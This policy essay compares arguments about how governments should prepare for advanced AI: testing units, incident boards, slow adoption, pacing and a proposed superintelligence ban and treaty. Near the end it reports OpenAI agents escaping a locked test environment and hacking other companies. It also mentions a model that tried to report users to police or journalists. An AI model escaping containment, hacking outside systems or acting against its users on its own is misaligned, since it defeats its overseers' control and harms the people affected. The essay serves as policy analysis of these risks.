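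Winter and Bullock also want definitions that an agency can update. In 2024 California's legislature passed an AI safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the threshold quickly, whereas legislators would have had to pass a new bill. Giving an agency this power weakens democratic control, since voters cannot remove the officials who write the new definition. Winter and Bullock accept this trade-off if legislators limit the agency's authority and supervise it.

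The list also includes government testing of models, support for independent testers, and security for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so if a foreign intelligence service stole them, the government could no longer delay the model's release while hospitals and banks repaired their defences. Winter and Bullock propose voluntary security standards, which companies might have to meet to win federal contracts.

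They also oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws before Congress passes its own. Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, so a ban would be hard to reverse and might leave the blocked state laws without a federal replacement.

Most of these measures help a government gather information. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, focuses more on how a government acts on that information. The report, published in November 2025 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends three capacities. Situational awareness is the ability to detect and understand what new AI systems can do. Policy agility is the ability to change policy quickly, and incident response is the ability to contain the damage when something goes wrong and learn from it.

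The case for agility is that AI advances faster than governments can write rules for it. An American regulation typically takes two or three years from proposal to final form. In the 180 days that the Trump administration spent on its AI Action Plan in 2025, the length of software task that AI models could complete nearly tripled. Egan and colleagues therefore want officials to write playbooks in advance, setting out which legal powers they could use against each kind of threat. Regular reports would keep Congress informed so that it could pass emergency laws quickly, as it did in March 2020, when the main pandemic relief act took little more than a week from the start of negotiations to the president's signature.

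Egan and colleagues propose joint incident-response exercises with AI companies and a board to investigate serious incidents. An earlier board for cyber-attacks shows why outside investigators are useful. After Chinese hackers broke into American government email accounts in 2023, Microsoft published a wrong explanation of how they had done it. The board found that the company had made a series of avoidable errors. But that board completed only three major investigations and could not compel anyone to give evidence, so Egan and colleagues would give the new one full-time members and subpoena power.

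Egan and colleagues argue that building this capacity would also help the AI industry, because they fear that a major AI accident would cause a backlash like the one against nuclear power. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody, but after it and the far worse disaster at Chernobyl, the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years. However, the United States already had a specialist nuclear regulator in 1979, and the plant's containment worked as designed. This weakens their example, since it suggests that good preparation may limit the damage from an accident without preventing the panic.

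### Support across party lines

Both main parties in the United States and Britain have backed some version of this programme. President Biden's 2023 order on AI and President Trump's AI Action Plan both stressed hiring AI experts, and Trump's plan also has a section on building up AI evaluation. In Britain, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government and Keir Starmer's Labour government both judged the AI Security Institute partly by how many researchers it hired from leading AI companies. Members of both American parties have sponsored the whistleblower bill and, according to the Federation of American Scientists, bills in both chambers of Congress to give the testing unit a basis in law. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, has made its own proposals for government AI expertise. OpenAI and Anthropic have also asked for a bigger testing unit.

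Agreement in principle has not produced much legislation. The whistleblower bill, introduced in May 2025, had not advanced by that November. Winter and Bullock complain that Washington treated another bipartisan bill, on a federal evaluation programme, as a way to send a message rather than as one with a serious chance of passing.

### An illustrative calculation

This preparation could be worth the money even if it reduced the expected harm from AI only slightly. Suppose, for illustration, that a government spends $100 million a year for five years, and that there is a 10% chance of AI causing a loss of $1 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion, and the total spending of $500 million is 0.5% of that. The spending therefore pays for itself if it cuts the expected loss by at least 0.5%, for example by lowering the chance of the disaster from 10% to 9.95% or by limiting the damage to $995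 billion.

The annual figure is realistic. Egan and colleagues propose $59.2 million a year for the American unit, enough for 100 staff, while the Federation of American Scientists suggests $67–155 million a year plus $155–275 million to set it up. The table shows the same calculation for each plan, and for a sceptic's estimate of a 1% chance of disaster.

| Plan | Cost over five years | Cut needed if the chance is 10% | Cut needed if the chance is 1% |
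|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and colleagues | $296 million | 0.3% | 3% |
| Illustrative example | $500 million | 0.5% | 5% |
| Federation of American Scientists, highest estimate | $1.05 billion | 1.05% | 10.5% |

Winter and Bullock make a much bolder claim. They write that even if a measure had a 95% chance of achieving nothing, the other 5% would justify the cost a thousand times over. That would not be true in this example. A $500 million programme with a 5% chance of working would have to cut the loss by 10% when it worked just to break even. A thousandfold return would be $500 billion, five times the whole expected loss. Their claim requires stakes much higher than $1 trillion, though the stakes of a second Industrial Revolution might be that high.

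One version of their essay says governments should be willing to spend an "almost unlimited" amount on optionality. The version Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 456* says "an extraordinary amount", which is easier to defend.

The calculation also leaves out costs that don't appear in a budget. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the new agency leads to premature rules, and that those rules cost the economy $100 billion in lost innovation. That adds $1 billion to the expected cost, twice the bill for staff and computers. The cut needed rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, which is still small. The calculation also doesn't prove that AI testing is the best use of the money, since $500 million of vaccine research might prevent more harm.

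### Does capacity lead to regulation?

Libertarian critics worry that a government able to regulate AI may go looking for reasons to do it. As Winter and Bullock put the objection, regulators with hammers may "hallucinate nails". Winter and Bullock accept that this could happen, but they reply that reporting duties, whistleblower protection and testing do not lend themselves to abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. They also expect a well-informed government to respond less heavy-handedly in an emergency, which may leave companies better off than if officials feared their models without understanding them.

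Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, agrees with all their recommendations but doubts this reply. He warns that a sufficiently motivated government can turn a mild authority into something far more forceful than its drafters imagined. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* gives some support to that worry, because it also starts from capacity but proposes quite different powers. Winter and Bullock reject a system in which companies may develop only AI that they have already proved safe. Egan and colleagues want the government to be ready, if voluntary cooperation fails, to stop companies from releasing models with dangerous capabilities until they have shown that their safeguards are adequate. That is still a form of licensing, although it would cover only some models and would apply to their release, not their development.

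Political supervision is also a weak safeguard if politicians themselves misuse their power. Winter and Bullock cite the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, in which they think the government appeared to abuse emergency powers to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. They therefore do not recommend expanding the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president broad powers over industry. They also suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Egan and colleagues are less wary of the Defense Production Act, and want the government to consider whether it could be used to compel companies to share information.

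In July, Bullock (2026) restated the argument and admitted that nobody could promise governments would never abuse new powers. A reader replied that the Supreme Court had just ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices many technology companies. The reader thought it would be hard to build an expert staff in an agency whose leaders the president can fire at will.

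Winter and Bullock's reply is most convincing when applied to the scientists, since a chemist who tests models gains no power over a company. It is less convincing when applied to companies' duties, because a later government can expand them.

### The burden on companies

Winter and Bullock call the burden on companies negligible. Their main evidence is a rule that the Commerce Department proposed under Biden and later abandoned. By their account, about five companies would each have had to email the government once every few months about matters such as their safety tests and the security of their model weights. None of the companies objected to the basic idea when the department consulted them, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to what they would report and how often.

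The companies' response is good evidence that the rule was tolerable. But an email that is easy to send may still take weeks to prepare, and a company that reports a danger may suffer for it. Egan and colleagues mention a leading developer whose lawyers reportedly advised against helping the government test for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because the results might lead to lawsuits or regulation. They also describe the criticism Anthropic received for disclosing that one of its models sometimes tried to report users' misconduct to the police or journalists, though other companies' models turned out to do the same. A duty that applied to every company would at least stop the candid ones from looking uniquely dangerous. Egan and colleagues suggest that legal protection for companies that share information might reduce the fear of lawsuits.

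Other items on the list would burden companies more. Winter and Bullock want auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety policies, and they concede that audits are more burdensome than reports. Updatable definitions could also bring more companies under the rules. If powerful models become cheap to train and an agency lowers its threshold in response, the rules could reach start-ups with no legal department.

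Egan and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that the European Union's AI Act could reduce the productivity gains from AI by 15%. The act goes well beyond reporting, so the estimate does not contradict Winter and Bullock's claim about emails. But it suggests that the burden could grow as governments add duties, and that they should reassess it each time.

### An option that nobody uses

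A government might spend $500 million learning about AI and then do nothing with the knowledge, in which case the money would be wasted. Egan and colleagues concede that without the ability to act quickly, even perfect awareness is "meaningless". They recall that, according to the official inquiry, American agencies had the intelligence they needed to anticipate the attacks of 11 September 2001, but it was scattered across different agencies.

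Winter and Bullock do not say when governments should stop preparing and start regulating, and they expect people to disagree about it. They suggest "if-then" commitments, which are rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. For example, a law might require stronger security for any model that passes a certain test of hacking skill. Legislators would then settle the argument about when to act before an emergency. They would still have to agree on the test, and a company whose model passed it would have reason to dispute the result.

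Scientific capacity has some value even if a government never regulates AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that British and American government testers had helped them find weaknesses in their safeguards, which the companies could then fix without being ordered to. Learning about a model's abilities early can also give a government time to strengthen power stations or stock medicines.

The options a government prepares also expire unless it renews or updates them. The main powers in the US Defense Production Act lapsed on 30 September 2025, as did a law protecting companies that share information about cyber-attacks, and Congress had renewed neither a month later. The national plan for responding to cyber incidents went eight years without a substantial revision, and a playbook for AI emergencies would go out of date much faster.

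Collingridge's dilemma poses a deeper problem, because scientific capacity helps a government learn what a technology does but does not stop the technology from becoming entrenched in the meantime. While officials study AI, hospitals and banks come to depend on it, and its makers gain money and influence. By the time the government understands the danger, acting on it may have become too expensive.

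Winter and Bullock's answer is partly political. In April 2026 they judged that sweeping measures, such as a treaty banning frontier AI development, had no realistic chance of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe. They therefore advised people who want such measures to support capacity building now and keep campaigning for the rest. This advice is sensible as long as capacity does not replace rules. A minister who has just opened a testing laboratory can claim to be dealing with AI, and people who want to slow AI down fear that governments will use up the remaining time this way.

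## The case that preparation is premature or aimed at the wrong problem

Some critics would object to having the minister's laboratory at all. People often conflate their four arguments, but each could be true without the others. First, AI may spread through the economy so slowly that governments have plenty of time. Second, preparing for speculative disasters may take money and attention away from harms that AI is causing now. Third, markets and courts may already reward companies for safety, in which case early state involvement mainly helps the biggest companies or turns into licensing. Fourth, governments may be looking in the wrong place when they test models, because harm depends on how people use a model and how well society defends itself.

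Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made some version of all four. Their best-known statement is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world but remained tools under human control. They don't dismiss AI as hype, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* distinguishes their view from the "mirage" view that particular uses of AI are oversold.

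### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI models from progress in using them. A company trains a better model, somebody builds a product with it, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. The first step may take months, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last to take decades, as it did with electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines, which also meant hiring and training people differently.

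Adoption is slowest where mistakes can cause serious harm. Epic, an American health-software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting the doctors' own diagnoses. A hospital with that experience has good reason to adopt the next tool slowly.

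Access to AI is also a poor guide to how much people use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. A year later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its more capable "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after the models' release. Both figures are now old, and adoption has grown quickly since.

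Narayanan and Kapoor expect models to keep improving, so their argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. They wrote in the guide that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone doubt their view. Test scores therefore cannot refute it, but economic evidence could. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, is more doubtful about the size of AI's economic effect, which it predicts "will probably not be revolutionary" over the next decade.

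### What the economic figures show

American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Yet *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that this spending boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. Including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom raises the estimate to 0.6%.

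These numbers count the extra demand from building data centres and from shareholders who feel richer. They leave out any gain from people working better with AI, so they don't measure how useful AI is. Furman sees signs of such a gain but calls them "debatable and not large". The estimates also come from a single Federal Reserve model, and Furman warns in *What If?* that this model tends to show small responses and can understate effects.

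Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effects on productivity and jobs were small so far, and that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that output per hour rose by roughly 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but that a measure of efficiency that excludes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder rose by only 0.07%.

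Other economists read the figures more hopefully. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* states its view in the title, although the author admits that it should have said "probably here". The Economic Innovation Group's *Understanding AI and Productivity* argues more cautiously that the longer productivity keeps accelerating, the more plausible AI becomes as a cause. If annual growth rose from 1.5% to 2.2% and stayed there, GDP per person after a decade would be 7% higher than it otherwise would have been. That would be a substantial gain, but the United States has had productivity booms before.

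The best evidence for slow effects from AI comes from programming, one of the jobs where it helps most. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, to compare users of AI tools with similar developers. Tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity by 40%. Agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But with all three kinds of tool, the number of projects rose by only 50%, and software releases by 30%.

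People still had to review the code, test it and launch the product, and AI had not sped up those steps as much. App stores received more new apps, but Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that downloads and user reviews did not rise to match. Much of the extra software seems to have few or no users.

This strongly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since gains that shrink this much in programming will probably shrink at least as much in hospitals and courts. The bottleneck may not last, though. Demirer and colleagues expect better AI to take over some of the later steps. App downloads also miss programs that people write for their own use. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that programmers credited AI tools with 16.46 million public code changes in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier. That count, too, measures activity and not how much useful software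 came out of it.

### Where slow adoption gives no protection

Hackers can start using AI sooner than hospitals can, because a hacker needs only a model and a target, while a hospital has to buy the system, test it, train its staff and satisfy its lawyers. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They explain that their argument about slow adoption concerns jobs and growth, and that their argument about misuse rests on a separate claim, that defenders can keep up with attackers. Weak productivity figures therefore don't show that a government has decades to prepare for AI-assisted hacking. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April, American officials called emergency meetings within days, long before most companies could have used it productively.

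Automated AI research could also speed up without wide adoption, because it would happen inside a few companies that use their own tools immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a model cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. But they concede in the guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement.

They have come to take that possibility more seriously. In September 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to it. In July 2026 Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference that the framework holds "unless and until" such a break occurs. By November Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, had announced a non-profit, STABL, that will gather evidence on recursive self-improvement as well as on how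 AI spreads. A government that shared their view would need its own scientists to tell when that view had stopped being true.

Having more time is also not a reason for governments to delay preparing. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say the slow pace of regulation is a problem even if AI never spreads faster than it does now.

### Present harms

People who worry about present harms point to discrimination, surveillance, the decline of the free press and the loss of whole occupations. Narayanan and Kapoor think such harms matter far more than catastrophes if AI is a normal technology, because they arise when people and organisations use AI to pursue their own interests. They compare these harms to the overcrowded cities and harsh working conditions of the Industrial Revolution, which did not require any machine to malfunction.

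By contrast, they call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. Their example is YR4, an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements resolved the doubt. No measurement could resolve the chance of a nuclear war in this way, because it depends on decisions that nobody has made yet.

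They would also reject any calculation that starts from a 10% chance of an AI disaster. An insurer can work out the odds of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but there is no such record for AI, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. This criticism of the numbers is fair, but governments still have to decide how much to spend, and a finance minister who spends nothing is also guessing, in effect, that the risk is negligible.

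The YR4 asteroid is an awkward example for anyone who wants to set speculative risks aside, because astronomers resolved the doubt about it using telescopes and training they already had. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, whose members expect much faster change, argues against giving speculative risks lower priority and against waiting until a risk is immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to that position than the word "speculative" suggests, since they want governments to fund more research on AI's risks.

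The objection that preparation crowds out work on present harms has more force for expert staff and ministers' time than for money. The plans for the American testing unit would cost little by national standards, but staff and ministers' time are scarcer. The objection finds some support in Britain, where the AI Security Institute dropped bias from its work when ministers gave it a security mission in 2025. But that was a political choice, and testing for biological weapons did not prevent anyone from testing for bias too.

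A review in Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars recommend each other's work, notes that the normal-technology argument does not extend to laws on misinformation, deepfakes, environmental damage or lost jobs. Some politicians might still use it as a reason to do nothing about these present harms.

### Markets, liability and licences

Winter and Bullock describe the free-market position in order to answer it. On this view, AI companies will avoid catastrophes without government orders, because a catastrophe would ruin their reputations and bring heavy regulation.

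Narayanan and Kapoor hold a milder version, in which markets often reward safety and regulation fills the gaps. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive and had worse safety results, and its owner decided to close it. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. But Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, so its failure in the market depended on officials who could judge its safety record and had the power to act on it.

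It also helps that car crashes are easy for everyone to see. Social media companies have paid much less for the harm people blame on their feeds, partly because researchers still disagree about whether the feeds caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor also list older industries, including clothing factories, meatpacking and steamboats, where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost.

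The harm from an AI-assisted attack would often be hard to trace to a particular product, as it is with social media but not with a car crash. Someone poisoned by an attacker who used a chatbot's advice was probably not the company's customer and may never learn which chatbot it was. That would also make it hard to sue, and even a successful lawsuit cannot recover more than the company and its insurers can pay. Liability may well be enough for small, traceable harms, but for the attacks that worry security officials it is a weak substitute for knowing in advance what a model can do.

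The objection about incumbents concerns what governments might do after testing. If a state licensed powerful models or banned open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download, fewer companies would compete. Thousands of hospitals and banks might then depend on the same model and share its flaws, as computers running Microsoft Windows did when worms spread through them in the 2000s. Only the licensed companies' own researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs. A testing unit that only publishes advice has none of these effects, although a start-up may find it harder than Google would to spare engineers to work with the testers.

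Would testing lead to licensing anyway? Kapoor and Narayanan offer three signs that a government measure is "extraordinary":

- It restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm.
- It burdens those who make a tool instead of those who misuse it.
- It bypasses the normal process of making law.

They rank voluntary testing before release low on this scale, but they fear escalation. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of criminals' hands would find that open-weight models undermined its rules, and might then restrict those models, and later even the movement of researchers. They cite the American government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk and rumours of a licensing requirement as early warnings.

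Critics also cite the US government's attempt to control encryption, which keeps messages secret. Officials restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a "backdoor" that would let them read private communications, and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and later executive decisions undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The episode supports the fear of overreach, but it also shows that overreach can be reversed, so it is a better argument for limiting a testing unit's powers by law than for having no testers.

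### Testing models or strengthening defences

An office manager might ask a chatbot for a friendly email reminding staff to renew their parking permits, and so might a criminal who plans to add a link to a fake login page. The request looks the same in both cases, because the fake page and the stolen address list are elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor argue from cases like this that nobody can make a model that is impossible to misuse, and that the main defences must lie "downstream of models". For emails, that means spam filters, browser warnings and staff training. For biological weapons, it means checking orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These defences work whether or not the attacker used a chatbot.

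Critics are also wary of what test results seem to show. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam, but that is weak evidence of whether it could practise law. In one test of AI's power to persuade, a model tried to get people to give a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity willingly, so success would not show that the model could talk somebody into a dangerous act.

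Kapoor and Narayanan base their optimism about defence on the history of software. For years, automated tools have found flaws in programs on a scale no human could match. Anyone, including criminals, could download these tools, but the tools mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems best and can repair the flaws they find. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that defenders did less well in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

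But slow adoption affects defenders too. If a school takes five years to start using a new technology, it may take five years to start using AI to protect its records, while attackers can switch tools in an afternoon. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended and will be at real risk. If they are also right that organisations adopt technology slowly, it is less safe to rely on these organisations to defend themselves in time.

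Defenders also need to know what new models can do. A test could show that a new model finds flaws in hospital software that older models missed. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that freely available models are at most a few months behind the frontier, so the hospitals would have that long to fix the flaws. They agree that testing before release, if done well, could give defenders more time. Their main complaint is that governments focus too much on the models and too little on the spam filters, the DNA orders and the hospitals.

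### What both sides accept

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at nearly everything. In November 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan published a joint statement with three of its authors in Asterisk. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists 11 points of agreement.

Five are forecasts, several of which concern "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. The first is that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. The second is that strong AGI will not behave like a normal technology if it arrives within a decade. The other three are that most existing tests of AI will soon be too easy, that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 and AI may still fail at chores such as booking a flight, and that AI will matter at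 least as much as the internet.

The other six concern what people should do:

- Treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, since nobody has solved the problem of training AI to behave as people intend.
- Keep current AI from controlling critical systems, such as nuclear weapons and data centres, on its own.
- Require developers of frontier models to disclose their safety measures, have independent auditors check the models, and protect whistleblowers and outside researchers.
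- Build technical expertise in government to track what AI can do and how it is spreading, and to evaluate models, especially where national security is involved.
- Encourage the spread of AI through the economy, which is generally good.
- Watch for rapid gains in AI's abilities that a company keeps secret, because these could be catastrophic.

They shared an expectation that AI would still be unable to make new scientific discoveries independently in early 2029, which already looks too cautious. Carollo and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as an example of AI speeding up research. The result barely weakens the argument about slow adoption, because it hasn't changed how any factory operates.

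The two sides continue to disagree widely about the longer term. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years, while the three *AI 2027* authors who joined the statement gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI. Both sides still want the state to employ people who understand AI.

They differ more over what those people should study. Kapoor and Narayanan want research on how criminals actually use AI, which researchers have neglected, and on what goes wrong once ordinary organisations adopt it. A unit that only tested new models would learn little about either. They would also promote open-weight models and divide oversight among several regulators. They admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they want governments to be ready to change course.

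Their alternative would also require more from a government than running a testing unit. Legislators would have to pay for better defences at thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities, and agencies would have to cooperate and pass on warnings quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American federal government "isn't exactly well known for being competent" at such work. They suspect this is one reason restricting a few companies by executive order looks so tempting.

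## The case that preparation is too slow to matter

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

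Some people conclude from events like this that governments are preparing far too slowly. Unlike most sceptics, they think AI could become extremely dangerous soon. But they doubt that testing units, playbooks and expert staff will be ready in time, or would change much if they were. Some of them think institutions take too long to build. Others think knowing about a danger is useless without the power to stop it, or that studying the danger has become a way to avoid acting on it.

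### Slow institutions and fast models

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, applies the point to Congress, which may take longer to pass a bill than a generation of models lasts. Some bills rely on regular reports from AI companies, and Leicht asks what might go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027.

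Government preparation can look hopelessly slow next to AI progress. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that AI's hacking abilities double roughly every five months. At that rate, they would grow about twelvefold in the 18 months that the Federation of American Scientists allows for enlarging the American testing unit. IFP also estimates that Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months, but one of its proposed remedies, a national effort to find and fix flaws in open-source software, would take three years.

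This comparison is a little unfair because it sets the slowest things governments do, such as passing laws and building secure facilities, against the fastest thing companies do. Britain had a working team within months, and a team that has tested one model can test the next without new legislation.

The argument is much stronger if AI takes over most AI research. Leicht expects that human safety experts would then struggle to understand each new generation of models, and that even evaluators inside the companies might be unable to tell whether development was proceeding safely. Hiring people faster would not solve that problem, but slowing the development of new models might.

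### Knowledge without the power to stop

If government testers in Britain or the United States find a dangerous flaw in a new model, they can warn the company and write to ministers, as AISI did in November, but they cannot order anyone to stop. They might not even hear about a danger. IFP points out that neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack.

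The attack also exposed a gap in pre-deployment testing, which evaluates a model before its public release. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents escaped during a safety exercise and that OpenAI had not released the models behind them. A government with the power only to block releases could not have prevented the attack.

Frightened governments can sometimes take on new powers quickly. After Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos in April, the Trump administration took on what Axios calls an unprecedented role as "industry gatekeeper". But improvised powers may be crude. Leicht predicts that politicians without a better plan will shut down a company or two, or ban new models altogether. This risk is a reason to give testers legal backing and a plan in advance. It is more an argument against building scientific capacity without the power to act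 than against building capacity at all.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of AI development, especially of automated AI research. Mowshowitz reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The signatories write that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". They find it hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but see "a real risk" that AI's abilities will outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Society may therefore need the option to slow AI development to gain time. Competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and the world lacks the technical and governance tools to coordinate a slowdown across all frontier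 developers. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

The employees do not ask anyone to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as something to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. IFP summarises the first claim as saying companies are close to *fully* automating AI research, which is stronger than what the employees wrote.

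The letter had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote about it, and Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, reported 1,324. The signatories include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. An early tally using staff numbers from LinkedIn suggested that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's.

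The signatories can see inside the companies, so their worry deserves some weight, but the letter contains no data. IFP reviewed the letter's claims and found empirical support for rapid progress towards automated research, but less evidence on how dangerous that would be or whether pacing is the right response.

### Study in place of action

People who want AI development to stop see a request for tools as yet more preparation. In comments quoted by Mowshowitz, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt, called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but still too soft. Soares says experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he says, it would close immediately.

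Soares also objects to the letter's talk of "security measures" and "oversight" because these words reassure readers that ordinary methods can handle the problem. Soares thinks human security measures would be futile against AI that was rapidly improving itself. The same worry applies to a government laboratory. Its tests will always raise further questions, so a minister who would rather not confront the AI companies can keep waiting for more results.

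The companies' promises give this argument some support. Sanders' office says that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each promised to pause or stop if their models outgrew their safeguards, and that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. That is a little too harsh on OpenAI, since Mowshowitz reports that Sam Altman had said by late July that the company had at least partly halted work in order to fix its problems.

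It is hard to show that study has replaced action, because nobody knows what a government without a laboratory would have done. In at least one case, study made people want to act. Sanders' press release quotes messages between the escaped agents, which investigators had uncovered. Amodei cites an investigation of the same incident by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in explaining why he changed his mind about the pace of AI. Both would have had a weaker case for limits without that work. But neither has yet persuaded Congress to pass a law, so the critics can fairly reply that the added evidence has so far led mostly to proposals.

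### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency was running and had set rules for reviewing models.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that people could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

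Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The president would also have to seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

The first definition is so broad that a court might decide companies are already selling superintelligence, since current models match people at many tasks. The second definition is closer to what most people fear but much harder to test, because nobody can safely test directly whether a model could overthrow a government. Axios said it was unclear how much support the bill would attract, and Congress has not passed it.

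### A draft treaty

Soares's colleagues at MIRI have drafted the international agreement that such a ban would need. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main limits concern the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

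- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller training runs would be free of restrictions.
- Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

People could keep using existing models, but nobody could lawfully train another like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, because training it took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

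Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better AI algorithms, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their reason is that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds every year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then achieve it without asking permission. Eventually ordinary home computers might be enough.

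They would keep the halt in place until researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems, which could take decades. They think a five-year pause might cut the risk substantially but might not be enough.

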